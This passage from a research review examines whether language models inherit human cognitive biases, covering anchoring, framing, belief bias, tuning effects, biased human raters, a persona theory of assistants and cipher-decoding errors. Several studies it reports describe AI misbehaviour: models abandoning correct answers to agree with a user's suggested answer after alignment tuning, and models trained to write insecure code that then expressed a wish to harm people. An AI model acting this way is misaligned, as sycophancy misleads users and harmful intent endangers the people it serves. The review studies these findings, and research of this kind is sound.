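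Here are the average scores for each bias:

| Bias | Human tendency | Average score | p-value, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move towards an irrelevant number | +0.16 | 0.037 |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains become losses | −0.34 | 0.010 |
| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing in a failing project | −0.07 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for an existing belief | −0.14 | 0.227 |
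| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than gains | −0.59 | 0.256 |
| Availability | Overrate events that come easily to mind | −0.04 | 0.256 |

Anchoring scores were positive in all seven models, while scores for framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion were negative in all seven. Only the results for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable. Loss aversion had the largest average score in magnitude, but its scores varied widely across the five scenarios.

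One extra instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios. The average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### What a reversed bias means

A model that had converged on the correct rules would score about zero on framing, because the wording should not matter, while one that had copied the human bias would score above zero. The models' average of −0.34 fits neither explanation in its simplest form, because they were sensitive to the wording but reacted in the opposite way from people.

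Kraishan suggests that preference training may have made models overcorrect for bias. For example, if raters rewarded replies that resisted well-known biases, a model might have learned to shift its answers in the opposite direction whenever a prompt contained a familiar manipulation. Its answers would then reflect people's warnings about the bias rather than the bias itself. Comparing the scores before and after preference training would test this.

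The scoring could also produce some reversals. Some manipulated versions reversed the order of the answer scale, and Kraishan converted those answers back. If a model always chose the seventh of eleven options, its answer to a reversed scale would be converted from 7 to 5. The model would then appear to have shifted by two points, or 0.2 on the bias score, although the manipulation had no effect. The released data should show whether reversals are concentrated in these scenarios.

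According to the paper, an agent that cares only about average payoffs would also get a negative score on the loss aversion scenarios. Zero is therefore not the score of a rational agent, and a negative score is not evidence of an irrational reaction to an irrelevant detail. A model that came to maximise average payoffs could produce this reversal without overcorrecting.

The framing result also conflicts with other evidence. Three of the four large models that Bini and colleagues tested showed the human pattern on the two gifts, and Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were barely affected by gains and losses. The studies used different models and questions, and five business scenarios are too few to show which result is typical. Kraishan's models were mostly small or medium-sized and predated 2026, so the study provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026 or about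 much longer reasoning.

### Problems with something to work out

Reasoning models did better in *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models on eight biases using 220 scenarios. The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. The reasoning model o4-mini had the lowest rate, but GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, was almost as low at 17.9%.

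In the published scores, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave fewer biased answers on all eight biases than Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer. On average, 20.0% of its answers were biased, compared with 30.6% for Qwen2.5-32B. Knipper and colleagues claim a gain only for framing, which had one of the largest improvements, from 39.8% to 18.2%. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did no better overall than Llama 3.3 70B. It was less biased on four biases, more biased on three and tied on one.

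Reasoning may have helped because the framing scenarios can be easy to check. In one, a patient has to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon has the higher success rate, at 89%. Deliberation can easily correct a bias when a short calculation reveals the mistake, but estimates and business judgements often can't be checked this way.

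Some of the other scoring is questionable. In one example, the study counts taking 100 coins for certain over a gamble that averages 150 as biased, although ordinary caution could justify that choice. It also counts irrelevant answers as resistance to bias. Because it measures the share of biased answers rather than the change between two versions of a question, it could not detect most of the reversals that Kraishan reports.

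*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it switched thinking on and off in the same models. It measured how much more a source swayed a model when the source described a plausible method than when it gave minimal detail. With thinking on, this effect rose from 0.48 to 0.53 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.11 to 0.24 in Qwen3 32B. It rose slightly in Claude Opus 4.5 and fell slightly in Claude Haiku 4.5. In all four models, a plausible method was already persuasive with thinking off, and turning thinking on did not correct this. Paying attention to a method is sensible, but numbers with no sound basis were almost as persuasive as the plausible method.

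Reasoning does reduce some biases. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it reduced some models' unstated associations about social groups. The effect of deliberation therefore has to be measured separately for each bias.

### When thinking makes people and models worse

Deliberation can also harm people's performance. People who describe a face in words, for example, may later find it harder to recognise. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people and gave them to models with and without written reasoning. These are GPT-4o's results:

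| Task | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognise a face among five | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Notice a contradiction between two statements | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge how much water makes two tilted cups spill together | 38% | 40% |
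| Choose the best of four apartments when one is clearly better | 80% | 87% |

(The figure for contradictions comes from the largest of three sets of statements.)

Other models had broadly similar results on the first three tasks. All six models that could process images did worse on the face task when they wrote out their reasoning, though one difference was not significant. On the letter patterns, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same questions when it answered immediately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its score on that task changed little with written reasoning.

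The vehicle task shows how reasoning can go wrong. One feature predicted the correct label for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Models saw the correct answer after each guess, so they could memorise each plate's label. GPT-4o did this quickly when it answered at once. When it reasoned in writing, it kept looking for a general rule and got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, the same mistake people make when they explain their answers.

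Liu and colleagues attribute the shared failures to the limits of language, which is poorly suited to describing faces and complicated patterns and favours simple rules. This is close to the shared-constraints explanation. But explicitly telling GPT-4o to match the licence plates restored its performance, so on that task the problem was a habit rather than a fixed limit. GPT-4o could have acquired the habit from human explanations in its training text, or because looking for general rules usually works.

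Differences between people and models plausibly explain the other three results. Models have read a great deal of formal logic, which the participants in the original contradiction experiment had not studied. People do better with the cups when they imagine tilting them, which a model without a body presumably can't do. The apartment task overloads human memory, while a model can look back at every feature.

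Human failures still helped predict where written reasoning would lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of written reasoning and immediate answers. None of the samples had as large an average fall in accuracy. However, the 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are not independent.

More recent work finds similar limits outside these tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped models understand what people meant in social situations but made them worse at some trick questions about wording and physics. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. Long reasoning can be a sign of a hard problem as well as a cause of failure, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026)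 found that limiting the reasoning reduced errors on questions about other people's beliefs.

The length of a model's reasoning also doesn't closely follow human effort. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about sentences that people find hard to understand, but it still often wrote around 1,000 tokens, and sometimes 3,000, for simple sentences included for comparison.

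### Does reading in one direction make anchoring inevitable?

If more thinking does not remove anchoring, the cause may be that standard networks process text in only one direction. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) claim to prove that this makes anchoring and order effects unavoidable, and they extend the argument to people. Their argument is the most ambitious version of the shared-constraints explanation, but the proofs establish much less than they claim.

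The argument starts with attention weights, the shares in which each position draws on itself and the positions before it. If every position spreads its attention equally, the first of four positions receives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08

in total, and the last receives 0.25. Wu and colleagues conclude that an earlier position always receives more than a later one. Their proof leaves out a term that is zero when attention is equal but can be negative otherwise. Suppose that the second of three positions gives 0.1 of its attention to the first and 0.9 to itself, and the third gives 0.1 to the first, 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to itself. The first position then receives 1.2 and the second 1.7. The first position still receives more than the last, which is all that the next step needs.

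That step, the first theorem, is that reversing the order of some inputs will change the model's output. But one of its assumptions is that the output depends on position as well as content, which is nearly the same claim. The theorem also does not show that early information has more influence, since a model that gave the last item more weight would satisfy it too. And order often should matter, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things.

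According to the second theorem, an anchor must have some influence on the answer, measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the anchor reduces uncertainty about the answer. This does not establish anchoring, which the paper defines as movement towards the anchor, because mutual information would also be positive if a model's answers always moved away from it.

The paper estimates the minimum influence, measured as mutual information, at 3.2 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, which is at most ln 11 ≈ 2.4 nats for a choice among eleven options and 0.69 nats for a yes-or-no answer. Wu and colleagues call 3.2 a rough estimate, but a value that high is impossible for questions like these.

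The third theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging the model's answers over every possible order. Ten items have 10! orders, about 3.6 million, so exact averaging is impractical. If a program instead sorts the items alphabetically before the model reads them, one run gives an answer that doesn't depend on the order in which someone listed them.

The theorems apply to people only if human memory works under a similar constraint, which the paper assumes. It predicts the effect of an anchor's position on people with the formula

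d ≈ κ × (1 − e^(−βL))

where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Wu and colleagues estimate β as 0.0127 from tests of 12 language models and take L to be 4, a common estimate of how many things people can hold in mind. The part in brackets is then only 0.05. To reach the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, κ has to be between about 7 and 11, and the researchers set κ using earlier experiments on human anchoring. The size of the prediction therefore comes mostly from human data and not from the theorems.

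In the first of two experiments, 289 people saw an anchor either before or after some background information, then made estimates. The anchor had more effect when it came first, as predicted. The paper reports d = 0.52, which is within the predicted range but inconsistent with its other statistics. The group averages (0.51 and 0.68) and standard deviations (0.20 and 0.23) give a d of about 0.79, and the published test statistic implies about 0.76, both well outside the range.

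In the second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering either two or six digits. Remembering six digits increased the advantage of early anchors, and the advantage was smaller in people with better working memory. This is evidence that limited memory contributes to anchoring in people, but that cause differs from the one in the theorems. Unlike people, who forget or neglect some of what they have read, a language model can still draw on every earlier word when it answers.

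## Tracing a bias to its source in training

If a model copied a bias from human mistakes in its training text, retraining it without those mistakes should remove the bias. But pretraining a large model twice is very expensive, and finding every such mistake in billions of documents may be impossible. Most experiments have therefore studied the later stages of training, which are much cheaper to repeat.

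### Models before and after tuning

The simplest experiment compares a pretrained model with its tuned version. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, did this for three families of models and three biases. One was belief bias. Another was the decoy effect, in which people switch to an option after someone adds a clearly worse version of it. The third was the certainty effect, which appears in pairs of choices like these:

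- $4,000 with a 20% chance, or $3,000 with a 25% chance
- $4,000 with an 80% chance, or $3,000 for certain

People tend to choose the $4,000 in the first case and the certain $3,000 in the second. Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they conflict with expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), so the person should also take the gamble in the second case.

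The bias score is the share of answers that pick a target option when the question should trigger the bias, minus the share that pick it in a control version. For example, a model that picks the target 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the control scores 0.20. A positive score means the bias runs in the same direction as in humans. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, so the score measures how much more often a model is right when the content supports the logic than when the argument uses invented words.

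| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003, also preference-trained | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
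| Mistral 7B Instruct, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All of these scores rose with tuning. The decoy effect was less consistent, and several of its scores were negative both before and after.

A score near zero does not prove that a pretrained model is free of the bias. A model that guesses, or calls every argument valid, also scores zero because the content makes no difference to its answers. Tuning may have made the models good enough at the task for the bias to appear. Lampinen and colleagues found belief bias in larger models that had only been pretrained, so the bias can appear without tuning.

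Tuning can also weaken a bias. Kraishan contrasts the results of Itzhak and colleagues with the intuitive errors that largely disappeared in ChatGPT.

### Exchanging the tuning data

Two tuned models usually differ in both their pretraining and their tuning data, so comparing a model before and after tuning does not reveal why the two have different biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated these factors by tuning two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each model's tuning dataset, which its developers had published. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists mainly of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5's, Flan, turns more than 1,000 language tasks into instructions.

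The result of tuning depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training examples. The researchers therefore tuned each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which made twelve models. They tested each model for 32 biases, 30 of them using a collection of management decisions with 200 scenarios per bias. In one scenario, a manager decides how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In the version that tests for anchoring, the model first has to answer whether the manager will allocate more than 74%.

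Some scores varied greatly between random seeds. For example, T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. Averaging the three runs gave steadier scores, but these averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases are close together. If pretraining matters most, the six OLMo models should be closer to one another than to the T5 models. If tuning data matter most, the models tuned on Flan should form one group and those tuned on Tulu-2 another.

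One measure of how well a grouping fits is the silhouette score. For each model, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The average score is close to 1 for compact groups that are far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
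|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
| By tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |

Only the grouping by pretrained model was significantly better than chance. A program that sorted the models into two groups without information about their training also reached 0.104. When the researchers used the scores for individual scenarios instead, both groupings were better than chance, but the grouping by pretrained model still fitted better (0.066 compared with 0.034).

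These effects are small. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to other models, and those with the same tuning data were about 4% closer. A silhouette score of 0.104 also means the groups overlap heavily.

The study's design may have understated the influence of tuning. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained a limited set of added values and left the original network unchanged. They also used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. For belief bias on valid arguments, T5 scored 0.10 after this lighter tuning, compared with 0.50 for the developer's fully tuned version.

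The researchers found the same grouping in six models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other teams had fully tuned, so the lighter method can't fully explain it. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so this is a weak test.

### How both results can hold

The belief bias scores on valid arguments show that tuning can strengthen a bias that depends on pretraining. The tuned scores are averages of three runs.

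| Pretrained model | Before tuning | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Both models scored near zero before tuning. Tuning on either dataset lowered OLMo's score and raised T5's, so the direction of the change depended on the pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, or latent bias, and that tuning affects how it appears in the answers. *Instructed to Bias* measured how much tuning changes a model's scores, while the later experiment examined why tuned models differ from one another.

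Questions of opinion provide similar evidence. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 4,442 prompts that each had many plausible answers. The models often settled on one answer, but only about a quarter of these preferences persisted when the researchers reframed the question. The persistent preferences came from pretraining more often than the others did and were harder to remove. However, they are not reasoning errors, because the models were choosing between acceptable answers.

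### What "from pretraining" leaves open

The 2025 experiment does not establish that models inherit biases from human errors in their pretraining text, though Song and colleagues cite it as support for that claim. Grouping models by their scores can only reveal how they differ. If OLMo and T5 had copied a bias from people equally well, that bias would not help separate them.

Many of the biases that separated OLMo and T5 were not human-like. When OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2, 22 of its 32 average bias scores were within 0.1 of zero, five were higher, in the human direction, and five were lower, in the opposite direction. Its belief bias on valid arguments was reversed, since it accepted fewer valid arguments with believable conclusions than with invented words. T5 tuned on Flan looked more human, with 11 scores above 0.1 and one below −0.1. People wrote most of the text that both models learned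 from, so copying alone does not easily explain why only one of them developed mostly human-like biases.

"Pretraining" covers at least four possible causes, each of which needs its own experiment:

| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Human mistakes in the text | Remove the mistakes and leave everything else |
| Other patterns in the text, such as how often valid arguments have believable conclusions | Change how common the pattern is without adding mistakes |
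| The design of the network | Train different designs on the same text |
| The prediction task | Train the same design on the same text with a different task |

Comparing OLMo with T5 cannot separate these causes because the models differ in too many ways. They were trained on different text, and T5 is larger. OLMo was trained to predict the next piece of text and can use only the text before it, while T5 was trained to fill in gaps and can use the text on both sides. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, size and training task, so differences in their training text are a more likely cause in their case, but their developers have not published that text.

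Only the first cause in the table is strictly an inheritance of human errors. Patterns in sensible text could produce the same bias under the shared-constraints or one-process explanations. Itzhak and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. They list the choice of texts, wording, filtering and division of text into tokens as possible influences, and suggest tracking bias scores during pretraining and tracing biased answers to particular training examples.

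### Biases that appear mostly after tuning

Pretraining is not the main source of every bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how easily misleading cues change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. For example, a user might add "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", or the prompt might include solved examples with wrong answers. The researchers counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the answer the cue suggested when it was present.

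| Model | Switches before tuning | Switches after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A model can switch only on questions it gets right without the cue, so weaker pretrained models had fewer chances to switch. That is unlikely to explain a difference as large as Llama's. Qwen may be an exception because its developer used tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, but the researchers could not test this.

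They also looked for signs of the cues in the pretrained networks' activations. In the four families other than Qwen, they found a clear trace of the user's suggested answer and only faint traces of the other cues. Pretraining may therefore have created a tendency to go along with another person's opinion, which tuning greatly strengthened. But agreeing with a user is a different fault from the conjunction fallacy or belief bias, and may have a different origin.

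### Biased raters

Preference training offers another route for human bias. Developers usually train a reward model, a second network that learns to score replies from the choices of human raters. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the standard assumption about these choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

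Here r is the score of a reply, and β measures how consistently raters prefer the better reply. If three in four raters prefer a reply with a fallacy to a correct one, and β is 1, the best-fitting score for the reply with the fallacy is higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The formula models mistakes as random noise around the raters' true preferences, so when most raters make the same mistake, the reply they wrongly prefer gets the higher score.

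Training can then exaggerate the raters' error. A common method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/τ), where d is the difference in their scores and τ is the strength of the penalty. With d = ln 3 and τ = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 3² = 9. A model that chose the fallacy half the time would then choose it 90% of the time, more often than the raters did. (The value of τ is only an illustration.)

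Horter and colleagues tried to correct for cognitive bias in the ratings used to train a reward model. They used an AI judge to estimate whether each rating reflected a bias, then lowered a parameter, β, for the suspicious ratings to reduce their influence on the reward model. The resulting models chose biased replies less often than models trained in the usual way.

However, they created the ratings themselves, usually with three biased choices for every correct one, rather than measuring how biased real raters are. Real raters might do better than people who answer the same question unaided, because they can compare two written replies. Someone who gets the Linda problem wrong might still prefer a reply that explains why "bank teller" is more probable.

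Direct evidence about preference training is mixed. The certainty effect was much stronger in davinci-003, which had preference training, than in davinci-002 (0.67 compared with 0.24), while belief bias rose only slightly. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. Ge and colleagues found no systematic change in how the small Olmo 3 models chose between gambles after preference training. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that aligning models with human preferences may spread bias, and that this alignment reduces overt biases but apparently not covert ones.

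Even a bias in the reward model may come from pretraining rather than from the raters. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) reports that the reward model's preferences partly reflect the model it was built from. Reward models based on Llama favoured words about agency, while those based on Gemma favoured words about communion (connection with others). The difference persisted even when the preference data and training procedure were identical. This finding concerns values rather than logic, but it means that removing biased ratings might not be enough to remove a bias from the reward model.

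### Copying a bias from a description

A model might also pick up a bias from text that describes it as a bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether descriptions of human choices influence GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B.

Researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that they were worth exactly the same. In one experiment, the models also learned that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery with an equal chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a certain sum in one of the currencies. They took the certain sum more often when it was in Tenits, the currency people preferred. By the researchers' count, this preference affected 37.5% of the runs when the certain sum was 10 units and 17% when it was only 5.

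In another experiment, the models learned that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make the same choice, because 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's written answers always interpreted the choices as showing a preference for one currency.

The wording partly explains this mistake. The prompt introduced the choices by saying that people tend to treat the currencies differently, and in every example people chose the same currency. As in the Linda problem, a reader might assume that this information was there for a reason. That makes it reasonable to conclude that people like Tenits, but not to give up half the money for them.

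The researchers also tested loss aversion, using coin tosses with a possible gain of $6 and different possible losses. They estimated each model's loss aversion, λ, from the largest loss it accepted and the smallest it rejected. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects $5,

λ = ½ × (6/4 + 6/5) = 1.35

A λ of 1 means that losses and gains have equal weight. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 when the models read about an invented experiment with loss-averse participants, and about 0.93 when the participants leaned towards gains instead. GPT-4o's average changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no reliable difference, although a small sample is much weaker evidence about people in general.

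Finally, the models read the abstract of one of three reviews of human loss aversion, which estimated λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The higher the estimate, the more loss-averse the models' choices were. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract with the highest estimate and 1.04 after the one with the lowest, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. Qwen's moved only from 1.17 to 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its values were 1.52 and 1.08.

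Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. They stress that the models copied loss aversion even from a paper that treats it as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided", which could mean to choose as the people in the paper did. A person given the same instruction might also give answers that don't reflect their own preferences.

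Copying from a prompt also differs from copying in training. A paper in the prompt is available to the model as it answers but does not change the network, while a paper in the training text is one of a vast number of documents that each adjust the network slightly. The model could learn from the training paper that people are loss-averse, and use this to answer questions about people, without becoming loss-averse in its own choices.

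GPT-4o's result without a paper in the prompt suggests that this is what happened. Its training text almost certainly included many descriptions of loss aversion, some with estimates of λ of about 2, yet its λ was only 1.09. If papers in the training text had the same effect as papers in the prompt, λ should have been much higher.

A better test would be to train a model further on papers that report strong or weak loss aversion, then ask it to make choices with no paper in the prompt. Related experiments suggest that descriptions can change a model's behaviour. One team trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of such replies. But those statements were about the assistant, while papers on loss aversion are about people, so the papers' effect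 on the model's choices may depend on whether it treats the assistant as one of those people.

### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all researchers at Anthropic, offer a theory of how models produce an assistant's behaviour. They say that others had proposed the main idea before. A pretrained network can continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it has to represent what they believe and want. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. According to the theory, we can predict much of what an AI system does by asking what this character would do.

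The theory treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose that the network starts with a 10% probability that the Assistant is a careful reasoner and a 90% probability that it is an ordinary one. Suppose also that a careful reasoner avoids some fallacy 90% of the time and an ordinary one 15% of the time. After one training example in which the Assistant avoids the fallacy, the probability that it is careful rises to

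(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 40%

A second such example raises it to 80%. (These numbers are invented, and real training only roughly resembles this calculation.) If fallacies were part of a character, a few correct answers in training could reduce errors on quite different problems. Training on ordinary, conversational replies could instead select a character who makes more of the usual human mistakes, another way tuning could bring out biases from pretraining.

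Much of the evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. Models trained to insert security flaws into code also expressed a wish to harm people. This did not happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, since writing it on request is not a sign of malice. A model trained to use outdated names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century.

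Marks and colleagues also point to Claude's references to "our ancestors" and "our biology", which Anthropic had no obvious reason to train it to make. Studies of activations provide further support by showing that networks represent the Assistant with many of the same features they use for human and fictional characters, and that changing those features changes the Assistant's behaviour.

This evidence mostly concerns personality, values and self-description. It makes inheritance more plausible for those traits, but it does not show that a network copies human mistakes in logic or probability. A network's character need not match its reasoning ability, just as a novelist can write a brilliant mathematician without being able to prove the character's theorems.

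Marks and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain mistakes that few people would make. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. The researchers attribute such mistakes to the network's limited ability to portray the character. Their theory therefore predicts that a model will have human-like intentions, though it may not perform as a person would.

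This makes the theory hard to test on reasoning errors, because a human-like error can count as the character's mistake and any other error as the network's. The researchers are unsure how complete the theory is, and they expect that much larger amounts of later training could produce behaviour that does not come from any character. They had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, although such training grew substantially that year.

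In one experiment, the researchers found a distorted prediction when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message instead of writing the Assistant's reply. The message promised the model a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails, then stopped just before the result. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained network typically gave each outcome about 50%. This looks like wishful thinking, and later training must have introduced it. But the tuned model may have been avoiding text that leads to a harmful request, without any belief about the coin.

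A more useful test for reasoning errors would be to ask the same network to answer in different roles. If it commits a fallacy as an ordinary person but not as a statistician, the error comes from the role. If it makes the same error in every role, it probably can't do better, at least without more reasoning. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, the share of rational answers barely rose. Most of those errors therefore probably didn't come from a role that is easy to change, although one instruction may not be enough to override the character that training has selected.

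## Cipher decoding, text prediction and reward training

Pretraining can also produce errors through the prediction task itself, regardless of any mistakes in the text. Simple ciphers show this more clearly than most psychology tests because each message has one correct answer and nobody disputes the rule.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, CAT becomes PNG. To decode it, count back 13 places from each letter:

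- P → C
- N → A
- G → T (going back past A to Z on the way)

Shifting each letter of CAT forward 12 places in the alphabet gives OMF, and shifting back 12 places recovers CAT. Anyone who can follow this rule for a shift of 12 can follow it for a shift of 13. But a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text, because people use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers in online forums.

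### Common and rare versions of a task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this difference would affect a system trained to predict text ("autoregression" means next-word prediction). They encoded 100 ordinary sentences from a news site with every shift from 1 to 25, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt stated the shift and included a solved example.

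| Shift | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 12 | under 3% |
| 13 | about 50% |

GPT-4 scored under 3% at decoding shift ciphers for every shift except 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text. Tutorials often use a shift of 1 because it is the simplest, and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. Difficulty can't explain the results, because someone who sometimes miscounts should do worse on longer shifts, but not fail at 2 and succeed at 3. Frequency doesn't explain everything either, since GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, which was by far the most common shift in the sample.

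The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the models tested. Every model except Gemini decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 noticeably better than those with neighbouring shifts. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, so it seems to have learned a more general method.

GPT-4 had the same trouble with rare versions of other simple tasks:

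| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Make a word from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful comparison because people write about ascending and descending order roughly equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other.

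### Likely and unlikely answers

The probability of the correct answer also affected GPT-4's accuracy. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% of jumbled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 showed a similar effect when counting. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

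Bayes' rule explains why a text predictor would behave this way. The probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

One of the test sentences ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own". Suppose that its imperfect grasp of the cipher makes the coded word 100 times more probable if the answer is "owl" than if it is "own". Suppose also that "own" is 10,000 times more probable than "owl" after "a bridge of their". The odds then favour "own" by 100 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

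A system that applied the rule correctly would show no such gap. The coded form of "owl" cannot come from "own", so P(message | "own") is zero, and its product with the probability of "own" is also zero. The probability of the answer affects the output only when the system is uncertain about the rule, and the effect grows with the uncertainty. GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and it once replaced one about a university professor with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

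The same calculation explained why someone with unreliable logic might accept any syllogism with a believable conclusion. People and models made similar errors on syllogisms because they relied on what is usually true. The models' errors on the ciphers are probably less like people's, because people have not learned the alphabet mainly from examples with shifts of 1, 3 and 13.

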